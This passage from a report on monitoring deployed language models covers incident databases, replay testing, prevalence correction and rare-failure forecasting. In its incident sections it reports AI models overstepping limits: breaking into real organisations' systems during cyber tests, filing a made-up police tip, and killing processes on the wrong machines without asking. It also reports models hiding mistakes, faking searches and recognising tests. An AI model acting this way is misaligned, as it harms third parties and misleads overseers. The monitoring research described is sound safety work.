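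One reply is that methods such as Clio show analysts far less than employees would see by reading raw logs. Another is that a company can ask for consent and respect refusals, but this leaves gaps in the evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's failure rates using only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic. If the invented assistant made most of its mistakes when reading photographs of prescriptions, a study with the same exclusions would miss them.

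The best reply is that failing to check conversations also harms people, since a company that never examines its dosing answers cannot protect the patients who receive bad ones. This justifies checking single conversations, with names removed and strict limits on who can see them and for how long. It is a much weaker justification for tracking one person's health questions over months, which measuring dependence would require, so the company should recruit volunteers for that.

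### Gaps between developers and deployers

A deployer usually has its own users' conversations, if its contract and privacy rules allow it to keep them, but it rarely learns about failures at other companies that use the same model. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about this, and Rao and colleagues list missing information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring. If two hospitals each saw one unexplained tenfold dose, both might dismiss it as a one-off, but a developer that heard from both would recognise a pattern.

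Developers that publish their model's weights have even less information. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it privately, so the developer receives no logs and cannot count failures or conversations, which it would need to calculate a failure rate. Its evidence has to come from companies that host the model, users who volunteer reports and researchers who test it. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

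### Outside testers

Outside testers try things that a developer's own staff may not have considered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. This 21 per cent rate comes from a cyberattack exercise with the usual safeguards off, so it is not an estimate of how often the model oversteps for ordinary customers.

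Preparing material for outsiders can also help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised internet access, in July 2026, missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the transcripts included an incident from January. The main limits of outside testing are that testers need access and time, and that they can't see ordinary use unless a company shares it.

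### Public incident collections

Since 2020, the AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. Its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which relies more on automation. The monitor's entry on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of whether the event was an incident or only a hazard, an event that could have caused harm. The OECD says the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

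These collections are free and include failures that companies would not have disclosed voluntarily. They help a team think of new things to test. But they depend on what journalists hear about and find interesting, so a dramatic chatbot conversation is more likely to appear than a slightly wrong dose. Entries can also become outdated. The OECD entry, dated 1 September, describes breaches at three organisations between April and July, but Anthropic disclosed the January incident on 9 September.

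Incident counts alone don't show how often a system causes harm, because the counts are unreliable and the amount of use is usually unknown. Suppose journalists report 30 injuries involving the invented assistant and five involving a smaller competitor. If the first has 10 million conversations a week and the second has 500,000, the competitor has more than three times as many reported injuries per conversation. That comparison still fails if reporters follow one company more closely. Reports can also double after a newspaper story while the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

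It isn't always clear what to count. The single OECD entry covers events that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts as three incidents across six test runs. The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in the 141,006 runs of the first search is a rate of about one in 47,000, while four in the 481 million transcripts of the wider search is about one in 120 million. Neither rate is the chance that a model with an open internet connection will attack a real system, because the runs differed greatly in the task and in whether the model could reach the internet.

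### Replaying past conversations to a new model

All the evidence described so far comes after a model is in use. OpenAI has developed a way to predict a new model's failures before release from old conversations, which it first called production evaluations and now calls deployment simulation. In the fullest account, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of failure. Grading models with fixed instructions then count the known kinds, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

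The invented assistant's team could replay a million past conversations with its next model. If the new model were no better than the old one, about ten replies would contain unsafe doses. The test would include the parents who write weights in pounds and the pharmacists who use shorthand, even if no one on the team had thought to test those cases.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of failure and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although the method included an improvement made after that model's release. They express the size of an error as a factor:

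error factor = the larger of (predicted rate / real rate) and (real rate / predicted rate)

Most predictions were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, where a factor of 2 means double or half that rate. Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are thousands of times more common than others. Even a crude method could predict which would be common and which rare.

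Among failures whose real rate changed by at least half between models, the replay tests predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. On the types of failure where the researchers could compare the two methods, replay tests were right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before. But a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well as replay tests on GPT-5.4 overall. Replay tests beat that forecast for 11 of the 20 failure types, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed substantially. Replay tests seem most useful for detecting changes in failure rates, and add little when the rates stay the same.

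The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

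Replay tests also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. The researchers used a separate GPT-5.2 detector to tell tests from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Williams and colleagues caution that a model that detects a test may behave differently and so distort the measurement.

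Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model that can delete files should not be tested on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real session from each pair. At first it chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. OpenAI later used a replay of internal traffic to assess GPT-5.6. In one replayed session, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them.

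People without access to OpenAI's private data can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. Open-weight developers can therefore estimate failure rates without logs of their own, although nobody has yet shown that WildChat works as well for models from other companies.

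Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs about three times in 100,000. The invented assistant's unsafe doses are rarer than that. Williams and colleagues accept that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million, and they recommend keeping targeted tests for such cases. OpenAI's researchers also studied only the company's own models and used its own graders, so replication by another developer would be valuable.

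### Responding to an incident

An organisation that learns of a serious failure has to contain it, preserve the records, find the causes and notify the people affected. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents of 2026 have an unusually complete public timeline. In each, a faulty set-up let a Claude model in a hacking exercise reach the internet, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

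| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A model breaks into an organisation's systems and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped from a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its transcripts and stops all its cyber tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
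| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and contacts the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident |

Containment took less than a day, but detection took about three months for the earliest of the April-to-July incidents and seven for the January one. Anthropic began looking only after another company's disclosure. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for victims to complain would not have helped.

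If the invented assistant repeatedly gave doses ten times too high, its team would switch off dosing answers to contain the problem. An engineer would then save the conversations, the model version, the system prompt, the filter settings and the current copy of the medicines database before any repair, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The team would also suspend the routine deletion of those records.

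Serious failures often have several causes. Anthropic found that it and its partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and that nobody had checked the connections properly or monitored the tests in real time. The instructions also told the models that they had no internet access, so the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between the models' behaviour and their developers' intentions. That judgement favours the company's product, and one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, so an independent review by METR is a sensible check.

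Problems with detection continued. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of unintended action on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

While carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected webpages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins and several other actions but did not mention forms. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic's report appeared 83 days later. The harm was small only because the police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according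 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It had already added a classifier after the July incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. A tool that detects unexpected internet access might miss a bad action on a website the model was allowed to visit.

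OpenAI has also changed its procedures. Over the summer it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases, along with six reports covering the previous six months. The cases included models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). OpenAI is also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

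Voluntary disclosure gives other developers something to look for, as Anthropic's July search shows. Since the company chooses what to publish, six reports in six months cannot show how often its models misbehave, and a company that published none may have looked less hard. Incidents can also improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after problems with it, and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that better results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

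### Legal duties in December 2026

Several laws now require some monitoring or reporting, but they cover different companies and different events.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed |
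| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Model providers that signed it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
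| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model can be one. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents and restricts investigations that would alter the system before the authorities have been told of the change. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. In May, however, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

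Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm to health. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider with poor monitoring could meet the deadline and still report months after the event.

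The two American laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports to California's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The false tip in Philadelphia appears to fall well outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

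If the invented assistant recommended an unsafe dose that put one patient in hospital, the incident would probably not count under SB 53 either. In the EU, the developer of the underlying model might have to report it under Article 55, if the model was powerful enough to qualify. The company behind the assistant could have a more immediate duty under medical-device law, which already applies and has its own reporting deadlines. That depends on whether the company intends the product for a medical purpose such as treatment, so its lawyers need to settle this before anyone is injured.

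## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Complaints and incident reports can show that a failure happens. To decide what to do about it, a team also needs to know its prevalence, which is the share of conversations, messages or users it affects. When a failure is rare, a small measurement error can be larger than the prevalence.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the invented assistant performs worse than in the earlier illustrations and gives an unsafe dose in 2,000 of its 10 million weekly conversations. Suppose also that it has 4 million users, that conversations average four replies, and that one conversation in ten includes a question about a dose. The failure rate for that week then depends on whether it is calculated per user, per conversation, per reply, or per conversation about a dose.

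| Denominator | Invented weekly count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,400 of 40 million | 0.006% |
| Conversations | 2,000 of 10 million | 0.02% |
| Users | 1,900 of 4 million | 0.048% |
| Conversations that ask about a dose | 2,000 of 1 million | 0.2% |

The company could quote the lowest rate and a critic could quote the highest, and both would be truthful. Real figures vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07 per cent of weekly users but only 0.01 per cent of messages.

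Conversations suit the hypothetical team because its definition labels whole conversations. Users would be a better unit for dependence, which develops over many conversations. The period matters as well. Someone who has 130 conversations a year with the invented assistant would have about a 2.6 per cent chance of receiving at least one unsafe dose, if every conversation carried the same independent risk:

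1 − (1 − 0.0002)^130 = 0.026

The risk probably varies between users, so a parent who often asks about children's medicines may be much more likely than others to be told an unsafe dose. The team should also watch the weekly total of unsafe conversations, because if use doubles and the rate stays at 0.02 per cent, the total doubles too.

### Why most flags are false

The hypothetical team runs a classifier over all 10 million conversations. Its recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 unsafe conversations. Its false-positive rate is only 0.1 per cent, but it still flags 9,998 of the 9,998,000 harmless conversations.

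| Invented week | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 9,998 | 9,988,002 | 9,998,000 |
| Total | 11,798 | 9,988,202 | 10,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,798 flags are correct, a precision of 15.3 per cent. Reporting the flag rate of 0.118 per cent as the failure rate would overstate the true rate almost sixfold.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

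Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for disease screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) by splitting the flags into true and false ones. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the classifier leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate.

flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

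Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flag rate = prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the invented week, this gives (0.0011798 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001798 / 0.899 = 0.0002, which matches the true prevalence of 0.02 per cent. The formula fails when the classifier flags the same fraction of unsafe and harmless conversations, because the denominator is then zero and the flags contain no information about prevalence.

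The answer was exactly right because the calculation used the classifier's true recall and false-positive rate. A real team has to estimate both. The next table keeps the same 11,798 flags but varies the hypothetical team's estimates of these rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected prevalence | Unsafe conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 90% | 0.031% | about 3,100 |
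| 0.10% | 90% | 0.020% | 2,000 |
| 0.11% | 90% | 0.009% | about 890 |
| 0.12% | 90% | −0.002% | impossible |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.023% | about 2,250 |

If the false-positive rate is really 0.11 per cent, the estimate falls by more than half, because an increase of only 0.01 percentage points means that about 1,000 more of the flagged conversations are false positives rather than real failures. An error of ten percentage points in the recall changes the estimate far less. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a study of antibody surveys, similarly found in simulations that specificity affected bias more than recall did.

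Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, the square of the standard error:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + R(1 − R)P²/m + S(1 − S)(1 − P)²/r] / (R + S − 1)²

F is the flag rate among n conversations, and P is the corrected prevalence. R is the recall, measured on m conversations known to be unsafe, and S is the specificity, measured on r conversations known to be harmless. If the invented team measured specificity on 10,000 harmless conversations, the last term would dominate. The 95 per cent margin would be about plus or minus 0.07 percentage points, more than three times the prevalence the team was trying to estimate. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 labelled harmless conversations, and the prevalence could still lie between 0.009 and 0.031 per cent.

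A negative estimate means that the assumed recall and specificity don't fit the observed flag rate, either by chance or because the team measured them on unsuitable data. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made similar points. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8 per cent, so any flag rate below 3.2 per cent gave an estimated prevalence of zero. That specificity may be adequate for a common event, but in the invented dosing service it would produce about 320,000 false flags a week.

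Replacing negative estimates with zero also introduces bias. In the antibody simulations, mainly because of this truncation, the corrected estimate was too high when prevalence was at most 5 per cent and specificity at most 95 per cent. A team that averages many weekly estimates should therefore include the negative ones.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged conversations

When failures are rare, a team can avoid most of this difficulty by having people check the flagged conversations. In a stratified audit, the team divides the conversations into groups and samples each one separately. It then multiplies the share of failures in each sample by the size of the group to estimate the number of failures in that group. The team does not need to know the classifier's false-positive rate.

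The hypothetical pharmacists read 1,000 of the 11,798 flagged conversations and find 153 unsafe ones. That implies 0.153 × 11,798, or about 1,800 cases. The 95 per cent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.153 × 0.847 / 1,000) × 11,798 = 263

They also read 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong. It would be tempting to conclude that the classifier misses nothing, but a clean sample sets only an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, finds the upper limit by setting that chance equal to 5 per cent:

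(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

This approximation is the rule of three. Here 3/20,000 is 0.015 per cent, so up to about 1,500 of the 9,988,202 unflagged conversations could be missed cases. The true number in the example is 200, and a sample of 20,000 would contain none of them about two times in three. Adding the two strata gives a range of about 1,500 to 3,600 unsafe conversations a week, and recall could be as low as 55 per cent.

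The rule also assumes that the readers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for drug trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events. If the pharmacists in the invented example overlooked half of the unsafe doses, the limit would double to about 3,000.

A plain random sample would give a less precise estimate for the same effort. Among 10,000 random conversations, the team would expect only two unsafe ones and would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding none. Even if it found exactly two, the 95 per cent range would run from about 240 to 7,200 cases a week. If the team read 21,000 random conversations, as many as in the audit, it would probably find about four unsafe ones, giving a range of roughly 500 to 4,900 cases a week.

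The team can improve the audit by choosing better strata. Suppose all the invented unsafe doses occur in the 1 million conversations that ask about a dose. If the pharmacists drew their 20,000 unflagged conversations only from that group, they would expect to find about four of the 200 missed cases and could estimate the rest. The filter that defines the group may exclude some failures, so it makes sense to check a small sample of the excluded conversations too.

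In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much an estimate improves when automatic scores are used to correct it as well as to group items for human labelling. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies and one set of judgements about whether cited evidence supported an answer. They first grouped items into ten bins by score, had people label the same proportion of each bin, and weighted the results by bin size. Also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1 to 5 per cent in the main tests.

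Their advice to begin with proportional sampling needs changing for rare failures. The events they measured were common, whereas a proportional sample of 21,000 invented conversations would include only about 25 flagged ones. It is worth sampling flagged conversations far above their share of traffic here, though Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling can backfire when scores are confident on cases where people disagree. They also found that when early labels determined which items were labelled next, and the analysis pooled all the labels, 95 per cent intervals contained the right answer only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. The hypothetical team should therefore fix its sample sizes before the pharmacists start reading.

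### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses machine labels for all the data and human labels for a small sample. The method estimates the machine's average error from the sample and subtracts it from the machine's overall result. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the machine works.

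A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human failure rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Suppose the pharmacists label 20,000 random conversations and find four unsafe, or 0.02 per cent. By chance, the classifier flags 30 of the 20,000, or 0.15 per cent, compared with 0.118 per cent of all traffic. The original method would then give an estimate of 0.02 + (0.118 − 0.15) = −0.012 per cent.

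This happens because false flags are so much more common than unsafe doses that their random variation swamps the human labels. On the invented figures, the human labels alone would give a 95 per cent margin of about 1,960 cases a week, and the original method would widen it to about 4,420. The best weight is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 0.015 per cent and a margin of about 1,820. That margin is 7 per cent narrower than with the human labels alone, a much smaller improvement than the stratified audit achieves by directing the pharmacists to the flagged cases.

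Prediction-powered inference helps more when the classifier's error rate is low compared with how often the event happens, such as when counting replies that include a warning. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the classifier's predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If a team trained its classifier on the pharmacists' 20,000 labels and then used the same labels to correct it, the classifier would look more accurate than it is.

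### When a language model is the judge

Language models that act as classifiers are often called judges. They are cheaper than human raters and can follow a detailed labelling guide, but their mistakes are systematic. A judge comparing two replies may favour one because of its position, so Liu and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. A judge may also lack the same knowledge as the assistant it is grading, and so pass the doses that the assistant gets wrong.

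*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to such judges, with recall and specificity measured on a set of human-labelled cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what goes wrong when the judge is poor, or when a team reuses these measurements (the calibration) for a second model that the judge grades with different accuracy. The formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the formula magnifies any calibration error in proportion to 1/J.

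Fiedler had two judges mark exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, which is hardly better than guessing. Applying one model's calibration to the other can therefore be seriously misleading, and in one subject it led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. If the invented company retrained its assistant and the new version gave more doses in teaspoons, the old recall figure might no longer apply. Checking this would require fresh human labels for the new version, which would offset some of the labeling saved by sharing a calibration.

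A high J does not guarantee an accurate prevalence estimate for rare failures either. The hypothetical classifier has a J of 0.899, but a tiny error in measuring its false-positive rate could still halve the estimated prevalence.

A judge with low recall can make an unreliable system appear reliable. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carried out transactions for real customers, the judge's recall was about 0.2. It flagged nothing in one dataset, so the Rogan-Gladen formula had no flags to scale up. The paper calculates that if a judge this weak flagged one case in ten, the true rate would be 29 to 56 per cent. This range is only illustrative, because the study measured recall over defect patterns and the formula needs recall over individual conversation turns. The paper also warns that a flag rate near zero is weak evidence about prevalence, and that warning does not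 depend on the range.

### Changes in users and classifiers

Even a well-calibrated estimate can go wrong when the mix of conversations changes. Suppose the hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of conversations about children, which make up one in 20 conversations, and about 0.08 per cent of the rest. During a flu outbreak, the number of conversations about children doubles, while total traffic and the number of unsafe doses stay the same. The flags rise from 11,798 to about 13,900. If the team still assumes an overall false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, its corrected estimate rises from 2,000 to about 4,300 cases, although the assistant is no worse than before.

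The true rate can also change with the mix of topics. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could disempower users were considerably more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and that they became more common over time. Such a rise could come from a change in the model, in who uses it or in what they ask, and researchers cannot tell which from an overall rate alone. Measuring the rate separately for each topic would help them narrow down the cause.

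The classifier may change too, for example when a supplier updates the language model behind it. The hypothetical team could run each version on a stored set of labelled conversations, which would reveal a change in the classifier but not in the users. To detect a change in the users, it needs new human labels every week. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) review an earlier method called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines machine labels with a few human ones to calculate a lower limit on the current risk. The limit stays valid however often the team looks at it, so checking every morning does not make false alarms more likely.

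### Forecasting failures that a test has not seen

Some failures are too rare for an audit of any practical size to catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict them from questions that came close to failure in a small test. They measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. A question that draws a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts would probably draw none in an ordinary test, but it is clearly riskier than one that does so once in a billion.

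The method converts each probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. On this scale, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, often predicts a straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above s) = a × s + b

After fitting a and b, the researchers extend the line to the score that one question in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a. If n is the number of questions expected after release, this is a forecast of the most dangerous question's score. The line can also forecast how many questions will exceed a chosen level of risk.

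Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, sent to versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

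A factor of ten is a wide margin. For the invented assistant, it could mean 200 or 20,000 unsafe doses a week instead of 2,000. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, instead of sampling whole answers and judging them. In a smaller test that did sample answers, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst question would draw a harmful answer more than half the time.

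Many tiny risks can also add up without any one question being especially dangerous. The chance of at least one failure among n questions is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If an AI system had 10 million conversations a week, and each had a one-in-10-million chance of producing a fatal answer, the chance of at least one fatal answer in a week would be about 63 per cent.

The forecasts depend on two assumptions, set out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The line has to stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of question that cause the worst failures in use. Random variation tends to make the forecast too high, but leaving a dangerous kind of question out of the test makes it too low. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the chance that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and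 the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

That result is a reason for caution about using the method as proof of safety. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment questions from the same source and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The invented assistant might be asked about a new medicine, or a new group of patients, that no test question mentioned. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, but it would require changing the product being measured.

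Better sampling can reduce the computation needed to measure very small probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically drops partly written answers that look harmless and uses the computation on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. It weights the answers so that the final estimate still reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines efficient estimates for single questions with extreme value theory, and tests its forecasts on 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests. Both methods still need a realistic set of questions. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, which matters more for an agent with access to real systems than for a model that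 only writes about doses in a test.

### From failure rate to harm

A failure rate is only the first factor in the expected-loss formula. If one in 50 unsafe doses causes an injury, as assumed earlier, the hypothetical assistant's 2,000 unsafe conversations a week would lead to 40 injuries.

The figure of one in 50 needs its own evidence. Suppose the hypothetical company contacted the users in all 153 confirmed cases and found that none had come to harm. By the rule of three, the chance of injury could still be as high as 3/153, or about 2 per cent, which is again 40 people a week. The users in conversations that the classifier missed might also differ from those in the conversations it found, perhaps because their questions were harder to understand.

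Srivastava recommends testing this factor by letting failures occur under controlled conditions and seeing whether the protections stop them. The hypothetical team could show volunteers a screen containing a wrong dose, with no medicine present, and record how many notice the warning. This would give some evidence about the interface, but less about how a tired parent would respond at three in the morning. Srivastava also recommends measuring harm against what would have happened without the system, since some users might have found the same wrong dose on a website.

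The chance that a failure causes harm can be much more uncertain than the number of failures. If the audit estimates 1,500 to 3,600 unsafe conversations a week, and the chance that each one leads to an injury is between one in 200 and one in 20, the estimate is 8 to 180 injured people a week. Having more pharmacists read transcripts would narrow the first range but leave most of the second. The team should report the two ranges separately so that anyone using the total can see where the uncertainty comes from.

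### A running estimate of risk

CENTRY (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) is designed to update an estimate of risk after every interaction. It treats risk as expected harm but does not observe harm directly. A statistical model predicts the monitored system's behaviour, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and updates its estimates of three hidden sources of risk: the data, the hardware and the AI model. It can then select a change intended to reduce the largest risk.

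Banerjee and Raju work through an example that also involves a medication assistant, this one for clinicians. Asked about taking two medicines together, it replies confidently, with no source, that no special monitoring is necessary. The monitoring model had given that type of reply a 4 per cent chance. The reply's surprise score is −log(0.04), or 3.22, above the chosen threshold of 2.5. The monitoring model then puts the probability of a raised risk from the data at 97.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the hardware and 3.6 per cent for the AI model. CENTRY responds by disabling a doubtful reference source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The forecast for the data risk falls to 2 per cent.

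Banerjee and Raju assumed all these values to show the arithmetic, and the fall to 2 per cent is a prediction from the same assumed model. They also prove many theorems, but each depends on conditions, such as accurate calibration, that would have to be demonstrated in a real deployment. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally on a large AI system or a benchmark.

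The 97.7 per cent rating in this example is a degree of belief about the data source, not a failure rate, and CENTRY does not determine whether the advice was medically wrong. If 4 per cent of replies normally fell into the surprising group, 10 million replies would produce 400,000 surprises with no change in the system. An assistant that had always given the same wrong dose might cause no surprise. Banerjee and Raju propose tests that deliberately degrade one component and check whether the right rating rises. Until such tests exist, a team could use surprise to choose which conversations to read, but it would still need human labels to estimate how many were unsafe.

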